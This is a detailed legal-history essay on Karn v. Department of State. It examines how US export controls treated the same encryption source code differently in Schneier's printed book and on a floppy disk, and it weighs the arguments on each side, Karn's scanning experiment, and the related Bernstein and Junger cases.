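# Karn v. Department of State and export controls that depend on the format of code

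## How the same source code received two export rulings

*Karn v. Department of State* was a lawsuit in the US federal courts that ran from 1995 to 2000. It concerned a floppy disk containing source code for encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The same code was printed in *Applied Cryptography* (1994), a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Phil Karn, a computer networking engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department for export rulings on both the book and the disk. In 1994 the department ruled that the book could be exported freely, but that the disk was a "defense article", in effect a munition, and needed an export licence. Karn sued over the disk ruling.

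A format-based control restricts content in one medium but leaves the same content free in another. The United States restricted encryption exports because the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and learns less from those it cannot read.

The book and the disk both contained source code, which is written in a programming language that trained people can read. Before most computers can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Second Motion*, the government's lawyers wrote that this takes a matter of seconds. Part Five of the book contains more than a hundred pages of C source code for fourteen cryptographic algorithms, according to Karn's (1995) *Complaint*, which opened the lawsuit.

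### The two rulings

The State Department administered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administered the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covered goods with both civilian and military uses and were usually less strict. Someone unsure which regulations applied could ask the State Department to decide by submitting a commodity jurisdiction request.

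Karn sent a commodity jurisdiction (CJ) request for the book on 12 February 1994. William Robinson, director of the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, replied on 2 March in *Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography* (1994). He wrote that the book was outside the department's jurisdiction because it was "in the public domain", which in the ITAR means published and generally available, not free of copyright. The book therefore fell under the Commerce Department's rules, which let anyone ship it anywhere without applying for permission. Robinson added that the ruling did not cover two disks of source code that Schneier offered for sale through the book.

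A week later Karn submitted a single floppy disk containing only the source code from Part Five, so that the two requests would differ in only one respect. He did not use Schneier's two disks because they also held other material. In his covering letter, Karn (1994) told the department that the only question left was whether it mattered that the code was on magnetic media instead of paper.

The department took two months to rule on the disk and consulted the NSA as well as the Commerce and Defense Departments. It had consulted only those two departments about the book. On 11 May 1994, Robinson (1994) classed the disk as a defense article under category XIII(b)(1) of the Munitions List in *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination*. His first reason was that the files were "not an exact representation" of the book's contents. Each listing on the disk had its own file, which a user could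 easily compile into a working part of a program. He counted fourteen files and thousands of lines of code, and called this "an added value" to anyone who wanted to build encryption into a product.

That reason contains two claims, one about exactness and one about ease of use. The first is weak, because dividing a text into files changes none of its lines, and Karn could have joined the files in a minute if the division had been the real obstacle. The second is more serious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Karn, thought it was the real ground for the refusal. In *Legal Cases*, its annotated index of the case, the group reads the letter as a refusal because the disk was useful for its intended purpose, whereas a reader of the book would have to type the code in.

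The State Department's later letters support this. Karn appealed twice inside the department, and it did not mention the separate files again in either reply. In October 1994 it relied on the wording of the ITAR and added that the source code was of "such a strategic level" that it should stay under control (U.S. Department of State, 1994). In June 1995 it gave the reason it would defend from then on, that the disk "can function to encrypt communications" (U.S. Department of State, 1995). It still cited the ease of compiling the code, but as support for the new reason.

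### Why a published program had no exemption to claim

Karn's main argument in both appeals was simple. The department had freed the book because its contents were public, and the contents of the disk were the same, so they were public too. The department's answer depended on how several definitions in the ITAR fit together. It went like this:

1. Category XIII(b)(1) of the Munitions List names cryptographic software that is capable of keeping information secret. The disk fitted that description, and Karn's own request described it as software for people who wanted to add encryption to their applications.
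2. Section 125.1 frees information in the public domain from control. This is the ITAR's publication exemption. The department read it as applying only to "technical data", which is mostly know-how: information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense article.
3. Software can count as technical data. Section 120.10(a)(4) brings it in, and refers the reader to section 121.8(f) for what "software" means. On this reading a published program for testing some other piece of military equipment might well have been exempt.
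4. Section 121.8(f) contains an exception. It directs people who export software alone to apply for a technical data licence unless the Munitions List names that software specifically, and it gives category XIII(b), the encryption category, as its example. The department concluded that encryption software was not technical data at all.
5. Since the exemption covered only technical data, encryption software could not use it, however widely someone had already published it.

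The reasoning depends mostly on the fourth step, which is an inference. As worded, the sentence in section 121.8(f) is an instruction about which licence to apply for, but the department drew a conclusion from it about what encryption software is. That reading is possible, and the trial judge later accepted it as reasonable in a single sentence, but it is not the only one, and Karn's lawyers never accepted it.

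A second gap is that none of the provisions in the chain mentions paper or disks. The definition of software in section 121.8(f) includes "algorithms" and "logic flow", and it does not exclude printed programs. To get two different results from these rules, the department had to treat the code on the disk as software and the code in Part Five of the book as information, and it did not explain why in its letters to Karn. Assistant Secretary Thomas McNamara came closest in the 1995 letter, where he contrasted the disk with material that explains the theory of how encryption software works. That describes most of the book, but Part Five is the program itself. In his complaint, Karn objected that McNamara had not addressed the fact that the two texts were identical.

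### From the appeals to the remand

According to Karn's chronology of the dispute, *The Applied Cryptography Case – Detailed History* (Karn, 1999), the department was supposed to decide each appeal within 30 days. It took about four months to deny the first, on 7 October 1994, and six to deny the second, on 13 June 1995.

Karn sued in the federal district court in Washington on 21 September 1995, making three main claims. He argued that treating the disk differently from the book was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision. He also argued that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that the decision was so irrational that it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

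Karn lost on all three claims on 22 March 1996. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that the court had no power to decide the first. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, barred courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article, and Richey read that bar as also covering commodity jurisdiction decisions.

The speech claim depended on which test applied. Rules that single out speech for its content get strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and it usually fails. The O'Brien test, which covers rules that burden speech only incidentally, is easier to meet. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction can be no greater than that interest requires. Richey applied the O'Brien test because he found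 that the government's aim had nothing to do with what the code expressed, and he ruled that the control passed. He rejected the due process claim under a looser standard, which required only that the distinction be rational.

While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton issued an order on 15 November 1996 that transferred control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's export licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, published the new regulations as *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). They came into force on 30 December, eleven days before the appeal court was due to hear the case.

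Little improved for exporters of encryption source code on disk. The EAR's publication exemption was more generous than the ITAR's because it took publicly available software outside the rules entirely, but the bureau excluded encryption software from the exemption. Exporting encryption software to any country except Canada now required a licence unless an exception applied, and posting encryption source code on the Internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreign users from downloading it.

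The bureau also wrote into the regulations the distinction between print and disk that the State Department had drawn by interpretation under the ITAR. Under a note to section 734.3, a printed book setting out encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, but the same code "in electronic form or media", such as a diskette or CD-ROM, remained subject to them. In the preamble, however, the bureau reported that the administration was still reviewing whether to control printed code that a scanner could read, and reserved the option to do so.

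The transfer did help Karn in one way. The new regulations rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no clause barring judicial review. Karn could therefore renew his claim that the distinction was arbitrary, which the court had rejected in 1996 without examining its substance.

Both sides asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to decide the constitutional questions anyway, but it declined. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), issued on 21 January, three judges sent the case back to the district court to consider whether it could review the arbitrariness claim and, if so, whether the claim was sound. They cited the usual practice of looking for a non-constitutional ground first. The judgment was unpublished, so under that court's rules nobody could cite it as precedent. In February the court added a sentence allowing the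 district court to hold hearings on disputed facts.

### The Commerce Department's refusals and the hearing

Richey died in March 1997 and the case passed to Judge Louis Oberdorfer. Karn first had to ask the new agency for a ruling. His lawyers did so on 22 July 1997 in *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (Bass and Cooper, 1997). They conceded that the disk held strong encryption that the rules would normally control, but asked for an exemption because the disk exactly duplicated Part Five of the book. If that was refused, they wanted a licence for unrestricted distribution, including on a website.

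The Bureau of Export Administration's reply of 22 August, *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997), classified the disk as controlled encryption software and cited the new note on print and electronic media. A footnote shows that the bureau also examined the programs individually. Three of them (MD5, N-HASH and SHS) compute short fingerprints of data but do not encrypt it, and on their own they fell into the EAR's residual category for items not named on the control list.

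Karn appealed within the department. Under Secretary William Reinsch rejected the appeal on 17 November 1997, observing that nobody disputed how the regulations applied to the disk. In Reinsch's view, Karn was asking for different regulations, which was a matter for policymakers. Three days later the bureau's head of encryption controls, Sefcik (1997), gave notice that the bureau intended to refuse Karn's licence request but would reconsider if he named specific users, uses and countries. That offer might have worked for a company with a foreign customer, but not for someone who wanted to publish the code to the world.

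Back in court, Karn amended his complaint and the government again moved to dismiss, arguing that decisions about what to put on an export control list were policy judgments that judges could not review, even without a statutory bar. Oberdorfer's order of 18 February 1999, *Karn v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), did not rule on that motion. It granted Karn an evidentiary hearing on his constitutional claims, limited to whether there were "material differences" between the disk and the printed code for someone trying to produce a working encryption program. Karn had already scanned code from the book into a computer to show that the difference was small, but the government drew the opposite conclusion from the same exercise.

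The hearing would have tested the factual claim that the distinction depended on. Oberdorfer left the date to a later order, and the hearing seems never to have taken place. Karn's June 2000 account of how the case ended moves directly to a change in the regulations, without describing a hearing.

### The rules of January 2000

That change was the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January 2000. The bureau explained it partly as an accommodation to open source software, which programmers in many countries develop together in public. A new section, 740.13(e), allowed the export of encryption source code without any prior review, on four conditions:

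- The code had to be publicly available.
- It could not come with an express agreement to pay a fee or royalty for commercial products developed from it. Copyright alone did not count as such an agreement.
- The exporter had to send the bureau a copy of the code, or the Internet address where it could be found, by the time of the first export.
- Nobody could knowingly export it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

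The bureau narrowed the last condition by specifying that posting code on an open website, where people in those countries could download it, was not by itself a knowing export. Public code that failed the royalty condition could be exported under a neighbouring provision with the same notice, though some foreign products built from it were then subject to reporting requirements. Most compiled encryption products still needed a technical review before export.

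The disk met these conditions once Karn gave notice, so he could now export it almost anywhere. But the bureau left the 1996 note on print and electronic media unchanged, so the legal distinction between them remained. Public encryption software was still "subject to the EAR", though it could now be exported under a conditional licence exception. A printed listing needed no exception because it was outside the regulations.

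The code was now effectively free of export controls, so little remained to dispute in court. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) reported that he and his lawyers had agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot, meaning that the dispute no longer had practical consequences. He found this less satisfying than a victory, but wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

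No appeals court ruled on the merits of Karn's case. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district court without reversing or vacating Richey's decision, and Oberdorfer never reached judgment on the amended complaint. Richey is therefore the only judge who decided Karn's constitutional claims, and no court decided whether treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act.

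## The case for treating the book and the disk alike

By the end of 1995, a few months before Judge Richey ruled the distinction rational, Karn and his lawyers had set out most of their case against treating the book and the disk differently. They argued that the disk could do nothing the book could not, that foreigners could already get the code, and that source code is speech whether it is on paper or on a disk.

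### What the disk could do

The State Department's final reason for controlling the disk was that it could encrypt communications. In *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (1995), Karn's lawyers, Bass, Trissell and Cooper, replied that the disk only stored text and could not encrypt communications as it stood. To get a working program from it, a programmer had to write routines to pass a message to the cipher and handle the result, then compile the code. The lawyers estimated that this would take a skilled programmer about an hour and thought it well beyond an ordinary computer user. Someone starting from the book had to do the same work after getting the printed lines into a computer.

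An encryption product for everyday use needed far more code than either the book or the disk supplied. Karn pointed out in *Supplementary Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, sworn on 21 December 1995, that the printed source code of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) ran to 895 pages. Its cipher, IDEA, took up 16 of them. Most of the rest handled keys, files and the user's commands.

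If that is right, the only practical difference between the book and the disk was the labour of copying the code into a computer, which Karn measured.

### The scanning experiment

Karn chose the book's 18-page listing for Triple DES. DES, the Data Encryption Standard, was the US government's published cipher, and Triple DES applies it three times with three keys to make it harder to break. The times below come from *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, sworn on 7 December 1995.

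| Stage | What Karn did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Photocopied the 18 pages | 5 minutes |
| Scanning | Ran them through a consumer flatbed scanner and text recognition software | 90 minutes, about an hour of it spent learning the equipment |
| Correcting | Compared the result with the book by eye, then fixed the errors that the compiler reported | 50 minutes |
| Testing | Wrote a short program to check the code against known answers | Under 5 minutes |
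| Debugging | Tracked down the remaining errors | About an hour |
| **Total** | | **3.5 hours** |
| Driver program (extra) | Wrote a program to encrypt and decrypt files with the code | 40 minutes |

The scanner made many mistakes, such as reading the digit 0 as the letter O and a vertical bar as the letter I. Karn caught some by eye, and the compiler caught others because they broke the rules of C. But a compiler cannot detect a wrong number in a table, since the line is still valid C. To find such errors, Karn needed test vectors, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. The book included some at the end of the listing, and his program failed them.

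The two remaining errors were misprints in the book. He found one quickly. The other, a wrong entry in a table of numbers, took about an hour to find, and he corrected it using the description of DES earlier in the book. The code then passed the printed tests and several more published by the government's standards institute. With the driver program added, it encrypted and decrypted a one-sentence message.

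Karn concluded that the book and the disk differed by 3.5 hours of work. Someone repeating the exercise would probably need less time, because Karn spent an hour learning to use the scanner and lost another to the misprinted table. Without those delays, he would have finished in about an hour and a half. His lawyers told the court that corrections took about three hours, but by his own timings they took a little under two.

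Someone without a scanner could also type in the code. Secretaries at Karn's law firm typed the 18 pages in 2.77 hours, and Karn estimated that typing and correcting them would take less than five hours in total.

The two texts were not quite identical, because some files on the disk corrected typographical errors in the book. Bass and colleagues answered that nobody would regulate the corrected second edition of a book differently from the first. That is a fair reply on the law, but anyone starting from the disk would have avoided the hour that Karn spent repairing the table. The disk, however, lacked the explanation of DES that he used to repair it.

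The experiment is good evidence that conversion took a skilled person little effort, but Karn was unusually skilled. He had been programming since the mid-1970s and had written part of the listing himself, the routine that prepares the key. A programmer new to cryptography might have spent much longer on the faulty table. Someone who could not program would have got nowhere with either the book or the disk. The format mattered most to people who could compile code and write a driver, but who could not debug a cipher or would not bother to type one in.

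### PGP's source code in print

At the pace Karn had timed for one listing, typing the hundred-odd pages of Part Five would have taken about twenty hours. He had already suggested on an Internet mailing list in April 1994 that a group could share the typing and that it "only need be done once". Ghosh (1994), in *Publishing code books*, objected that a whole library of ciphers was long, but thought scanners were good enough to handle it.

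People outside the United States soon tried to turn printed PGP source code back into electronic text. Hortmann (1995) reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that his mathematics students in Bremen had scanned a printed edition of PGP 2.6.1 and were converting the images into text. A much larger attempt came in 1997, when PGP Inc. printed the source code of version 5.0 so that it could be legally exported from the United States.

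*The History of Code is Free Speech* (Hoffman, 2020) gives an inside account of how PGP Inc.'s printed code went abroad. The company set the code in OCR-B, a typeface designed for machines to read, and Hoffman gave a boxed copy to an activist, who sent it abroad by courier. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry, but about two weeks later an official told the company's lawyer that selling a book was not illegal. The department therefore did not restrict this code, even though the publisher had designed the pages for scanning.

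The code filled 12 volumes and more than 6,000 pages. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting it, according to an account reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). The blogger recalled the last stage, at an open-air hackers' festival in the Netherlands, where up to about twenty people at a time worked through the remaining broken pages over two days.

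Scanning and correcting version 5.5 went much faster. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, published a first-hand account by Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who worked with the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher. Between Christmas and 5 January they scanned the books and corrected 5,000 pages in roughly 100 hours. They had a sheet feeder this time, but Nijssen attributed most of the speed to the books. PGP Inc. had printed visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, which scanners tend to lose, and had supplied a program for repairing the scanned text. Repairing a hundred pages took between half an hour and four hours.

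Karn had needed almost 12 minutes a page, and the volunteers on version 5.0 about 10. Nijssen and Schumacher needed a little over one minute, or between two and three minutes if each of them worked the full 100 hours. So how long conversion took depended heavily on how the publisher laid out the page. This is a problem for a rule that relies on print being hard to convert, because a publisher who wants to help foreign readers can make conversion easier.

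PGP also supports Karn's remark that the work need be done only once. Few people could have converted 6,000 pages, but once the volunteers had finished, anyone abroad could download the result. The conversion took a summer and dozens of people who understood code, but the delay mattered less because foreigners weren't waiting for it. *Publish and be scanned*, in The Irish Times, reports that a copy of the new version, presumably exported illegally, was already on a server in the Netherlands during the scanning. The volunteers wanted a copy that was legal to use.

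### Copies already abroad

Karn had made a similar point about his own disk. In December 1995 he searched the World Wide Web for its contents and found all of them in about ten minutes on a public site in Italy, where the misprints had been corrected. He downloaded the Triple DES file to his home in San Diego in 1.7 seconds, which he reckoned was less time than it took him to insert a floppy disk.

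The government's lawyers replied that some foreigners would put more trust in a disk from a known source such as Karn. Bass and Cooper answered in *Reply Brief for the Appellant* (1996) that anyone with doubts could check the Italian files against the book. The State Department had given foreigners an authoritative copy for that check when it freed the book from export controls.

Karn's lawyers also went through the disk's contents to ask what the control protected. The first listing, written by an Australian, was for the centuries-old Vigenère cipher. The disk also had code for Enigma, which the Allies had broken during the Second World War, and FEAL-8, which civilian cryptographers had broken. The lawyers conceded that IDEA might well be too strong for the NSA to break routinely, and that its wide use could reduce the intelligence the agency gathered. But IDEA came from Switzerland, and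 foreigners could already get it in ready-to-run form as part of PGP.

They found a precedent in the government's own conduct. In 1979 the government had obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed the material and a government laboratory was found to have kept similar documents in its public library.

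The Italian download is strong evidence that withholding Karn's disk did not keep the code from anyone who was online and knew what to look for. Most of the world's computer users were not in that group in 1995, and we can infer little from the download about finished products, the form most people would use. This point is also separate from the comparison with the book, because if the code was freely available in Italy, controlling the disk achieved little whether or not Schneier had published it in print.

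### Source code as speech

Showing that the book and the disk were equivalent would not have been enough to free the disk from export controls, because the government could have restricted both. In 1995 its lawyers told the court that the government was reconsidering the status of printed source code and that the law had not required it to release the book. Karn therefore needed an argument that protected both, and he relied on the First Amendment.

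Bass and colleagues argued that no legal difference could exist between text on paper and text on Mylar, the plastic inside a floppy disk. An encyclopedia on CD-ROM has the same protection as the printed set. Their best evidence was the comments in the source code, which are notes programmers write to explain to other people what each part does. In C, comments go between the marks /* and */. Karn's disk contained the same comments as the book, and since compilers ignore comments, they could only have been there for human readers.

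The comments show that the disk communicated with people. But the program would compile exactly as before without them, so they don't settle whether the government may regulate the remaining code for what it does.

On appeal, Bass and Cooper took a better example from the government's own brief. The brief claimed that source code speaks to computers, but it also quoted a line of the DES code and explained in English what it did, so the government's advisers at the NSA could evidently read it. A computer could not act on that line until a compiler had turned it into sixteen ones and zeros. Bass and Cooper accepted that object code of this kind "speaks to computers", so their argument covered the disk but not a compiled program.

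They then argued for strict scrutiny instead of the O'Brien test that Judge Richey had applied. Citing a 1994 Supreme Court decision on cable television, they said a rule that sorts speech by its content requires such scrutiny even if its purpose is unrelated to expression. The export rules treated encryption code differently from other code, and strong encryption differently from weak, so NSA staff had to read the code to classify it.

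The reviewers, however, were reading the code to find out what it would do once compiled. The content of source code is largely the same as its function, so each side could describe the review in terms that suited it.

### The courts that agreed

Marilyn Hall Patel, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was the judge who came closest to Karn's view of the print exception, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish it. In December 1996, Patel ruled against the ITAR's licensing of encryption software, and on 25 August 1997 she ruled against the Commerce Department's new rules too.

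Patel called the exception for printed code "so irrational and administratively unreliable" that it might lead people to censor themselves more. It was unreliable because the department might still decide to control scannable print. At the hearing, the government's lawyers admitted that people could turn printed code into working software, but said this took a good deal of skill. Patel found this baffling because it meant the rules made encryption available to technically sophisticated foreigners, who were likely to be the greater threat and the most willing to make the effort. Her reasoning is hard to fault if the government's main worry was capable adversaries, but less decisive if its main worry was how many people abroad would use encryption at all.

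Although Patel criticized the print exception, she struck down the licensing scheme because it was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The scheme had no firm deadline for decisions, no court review and no real standards for officials to apply. She did not decide whether the rules were based on content, so she never reached Karn's argument for strict scrutiny. She called source code "functional speech" and wrote that the government might still regulate it within the limits of the First Amendment. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and people who used, discussed or published his program, so Karn's disk remained subject to export controls.

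In May 1999 a divided panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision. It agreed that encryption source code can be protected expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion later that year when it decided to rehear the case, so the opinion is not precedent.

Peter Junger's case was more like Karn's, because the Commerce Department distinguished between print and electronic copies as the State Department had. *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (Fromer, 2001) explains that Junger, who taught law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption code on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code. The department added that an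 electronic copy of the book would need a licence if it contained controlled software, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that programming languages are more functional than expressive. The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed on 4 April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. Because the January 2000 rules had changed the regulations Junger was challenging, the court sent the case back for the district court to consider whether he could still sue over them. It did not apply strict scrutiny, the O'Brien test or any other standard to the regulations. Its holding bound federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, so it did not bind the court in Washington, D.C., where Karn had sued.

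## The case for controlling the disk but not the book

Four years before Junger won his appeal, Judge Richey accepted the government's defence of treating the book and the disk differently. The government made two claims. The first was that the State Department controlled the disk because of what a computer could do with it, regardless of what a reader might learn from it. The second was that the control was worth having if it reduced the number of people abroad who used encryption, even if it did not keep encryption out of foreign hands altogether.

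### Control by function

The rest of the Munitions List category supported the claim about function. Hunger, Holder and colleagues, in *Brief for the Appellees*, filed before the January 1997 appeal hearing, pointed out that the category also covered encryption machines, circuits and object code. People can't practically read object code, so the department could hardly have restricted it to suppress ideas. Anyone could also export published books and articles about cryptography, which would be hard to explain if the department had wanted to stop foreigners from learning about ciphers.

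The State Department's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed in December 1995, compared the disk to a gun. Someone can show a foreigner how a gun works by sending a drawing or the gun itself, but the gun is still a weapon even if the sender means it as a lesson. The memorandum also answered Karn's reliance on the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. It argued that nobody could turn those papers into a working device in a thousand hours at a computer, while Karn's own lawyers estimated that a skilled programmer could do so with his disk in about an hour.

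Unlike a gun, which fires as shipped, the disk could not encrypt anything until someone added code and compiled it. The lawyers replied that the Munitions List covers weapons that need some assembly, and that the source code was the essential component. The comparison is still inexact, because source code is partly like a drawing of a gun and partly like the gun itself.

The State Department had a better argument for refusing to apply the publication exemption to encryption software. The ITAR controlled exports but not distribution inside the United States. If publication had exempted encryption software, anyone could have made even the strongest program exportable by first publishing it domestically. That loophole explains the department's strained reading of its definitions better than their wording does.

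### Scanning the book or inserting the disk

The government's lawyers asked the court to imagine a foreigner who wanted encryption software and had two options:

- **Option A:** scan the pages of Part Five, proofread the result closely, fix any errors in the printed code and compile it.
- **Option B:** insert Karn's disk, add routines for input and output, and compile the code.

Someone starting from either the disk or the book would need input and output routines, so the difference was the work of scanning and correcting the printed code. The lawyers focused on which option people were more likely to choose. They could then concede Karn's main factual point, that a determined person could turn the printed code into a working program, and still argue that fewer people would start from the book.

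The State and Commerce Departments took much of their evidence from Karn's own account of his scanning experiment. Their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, written after the case returned to the district court, counted five occasions on which he had to deal with errors. Both sides had also agreed that checking printed code required someone who knew the programming language and understood cryptography.

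Karn's corrections took him under two hours, less than one might expect from the count. But he was an expert, and many people who could have used the disk would have given up on the book.

The listing for the cipher FEAL-8 gave the government a more direct answer to the claim that the two formats were identical. According to the State Department's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* (1995), the printed version contained an error, so even a perfect scan would have produced a faulty program. The disk had the corrected version, so for this cipher the formats differed in what mattered most to the government, whether the code worked.

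That weakens Karn's claim only slightly, because FEAL-8 was already a broken cipher, so a working copy was of little use to anyone with secrets to protect.

A larger weakness of the two-option comparison is that it treats each user as starting alone. The volunteers who scanned PGP showed that one group could do the work of option A and then give everyone else something very close to option B. So to defend the control on the disk, the government also had to explain why copies already on foreign servers did not make the control pointless.

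### The answer on foreign availability

The lawyers argued that exporting the disk would still spread the code further. Karn could send it to people who had no Internet access, and some foreigners would trust his disk more than a file from a public server, which might contain bugs or viruses. Karn evidently expected foreigners to want his disk, and the lawyers inferred that the Internet copies had not satisfied demand. They added that nobody could tell how many people used a program just because it was on a server.

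Defenders of the rule also objected to judging it by one disk. If a copy in Italy was enough to exempt Karn's disk from control, the same reasoning would exempt any American company's encryption product once a similar program appeared abroad. President Clinton adopted this position in his November 1996 order, which kept encryption under control even where comparable products were available abroad.

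In *Prepared Statement of Philip R Karn Jr*, written for a congressional hearing, Karn (1997) disputed the point about trust. People already preferred to download PGP and the Netscape web browser from the Internet, and developers commonly attached digital signatures that let users detect tampering. This is a good reply for technically minded users, but a weaker one for a foreign bank or ministry in 1995 that wanted a supplier it could hold responsible. Those buyers may have mattered more to the NSA.

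The government also argued that the control was not a ban. William Lowell, who ran the State Department office that issued export licences, told the court in *Declaration of William J. Lowell* that the department approved many items on the Munitions List for export after considering the buyer and the intended use. Karn had not applied for a licence when he sued. But a licence was little use to someone who wanted to publish, as the Commerce Department's response to Karn's 1997 application showed.

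### Judge Richey's reasoning

Richey first considered Karn's claim that the disk ruling was arbitrary. The statute barred courts from reviewing designations made "in regulations". Karn argued that this protected only the general categories on the Munitions List, so a court could still decide whether a particular disk belonged in one. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable". He thought that classifying individual items was part of designating them, and that otherwise every disappointed exporter could sue. He therefore dismissed the claim without considering its merits.

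He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code and the comments. In a footnote, he left open whether source code without comments was protected. He described source code there as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function", which suggests he might have ruled that it was not.

Richey then had to decide whether to apply the test from O'Brien, a case about burning a draft card. Karn's lawyers argued that the test applied only to conduct and that the disk was pure speech. Richey held that the choice of test depended on the government's reason for the rule. The government said the rule was meant to protect intelligence gathering, and Karn had offered no evidence that this was a pretext. Richey therefore found the rule content-neutral, meaning that it did not restrict the code because of any idea the code expressed.

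Richey applied O'Brien without difficulty until he reached the question of foreign availability. Karn accepted that the government could regulate encryption exports and that intelligence gathering was important, but he argued that controlling ciphers that were weak or already available abroad did nothing to protect intelligence gathering. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and wrote that even if it were a factual dispute, it was not one into which the court "can or will delve".

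This is the least satisfying part of the opinion. Under O'Brien, a rule must further the government's interest, and Richey accepted that this one did without examining Karn's evidence that it did not. He said only that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more cryptographic products to choose from. That is probably true, but an extra copy of a program that people can already download may not make anyone's messages harder to read.

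The judge also found the rule narrow enough, partly because Karn had not identified any barrier to spreading information about cryptography in other ways. Because people were free to export the book, the government could more easily defend its control of the disk.

Karn conceded that encrypting a message took more time and effort with the book than with the disk, and Richey found this enough to satisfy the looser due process standard.

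His opinion left four matters undecided:

- whether exporting the disk would actually harm national security, given the copies already abroad
- whether the disk was itself a working encryption device, since the two sides agreed on the steps needed to make it encrypt
- whether the government could have controlled the book as well
- whether the First Amendment protects source code without comments

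Harm was the most important of these for judging whether the policy was sensible. Richey ruled that the government could control the disk without proving in court that the control worked.

### Three meanings of "incoherent"

Calling the distinction between disk and book incoherent could mean that it was irrational, that it had loopholes or that it was ineffective. The evidence differs for each charge.

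A rule is irrational if the distinction it draws has nothing to do with its purpose, as it would be if only disks with blue labels needed a licence. Treating the book and the disk differently was rational because the government wanted to limit how many people abroad used strong encryption, and the disk was easier to use. Winning on this point in court proves little by itself. As Hunger and colleagues stressed, judges had to uphold the distinction if any "reasonably conceivable" facts could justify it, and the government did not have to produce evidence. Karn's experiment, however, supplied evidence of a difference between the two.

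A rule can be rational even if people can get around it. The government's lawyers quoted a decision that used the minimum driving age as an example. A fifteen-year-old who would drive well cannot overturn that rule, even though it fits them badly. The comparison understates the problem with controlling code. A good young driver does not put other fifteen-year-olds on the road, but one person who scans a book and posts the result can supply the code to everyone with Internet access.

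The control on Karn's disk was meant to limit the use of strong encryption abroad, but it probably had very little effect, since anyone online could get the same code from Italy. The evidence on encryption controls as a whole is more mixed. Karn himself told Congress that the controls had kept strong ciphers out of the new American digital cellular phone systems, because the industry chose weak ones that could pass export review. He meant this as a criticism, but it suggests that the controls did affect mass-market products. It does not show that controlling source code on disks contributed to that effect.

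Outsiders could not settle the question, because the government closely guarded information about which ciphers the NSA could break. On the public evidence, the distinction between disk and book was rational, but people could get around it, and the control on this disk was probably ineffective.

### Consistency could have meant controlling the book

The government's position contained an inconsistency. The government controlled the disk because the code could encrypt messages, yet it admitted that the printed code could do so too once someone had scanned and corrected it. Karn wanted the department to resolve this by lifting the controls on the disk, but the department could also have resolved it by restricting the book.

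In 1995, the State Department's lawyers told Richey that if Karn was right about how easily people could convert printed code, this "would arguably place both forms" of the code on the Munitions List. They argued that an agency could deal with a problem "one step at a time", and that the department had started with the disk. The following year, they told the appeals court that the government might reconsider printed code as scanners improved.

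In its December 1996 rules, the Commerce Department formally reserved the option to control exports of printed encryption code that could be scanned into a computer. The reservation covered object code as well as source code, so a publisher could not be sure of avoiding controls by printing the program as ones and zeros.

Karn understood that his argument could also support controlling the book. In *Re*, a January 1997 email to a cryptography mailing list, Karn (1997) wrote that it was "far more consistent" to treat both the book and the disk as munitions than to separate them, but he thought this stricter position had even less chance of surviving in court. He also repeated a rumour that the State Department had overruled an NSA recommendation to control the book. The rumour remains unconfirmed, although the State Department had consulted the Defense Department about the book, and the NSA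 did advise on encryption requests on the Defense Department's behalf.

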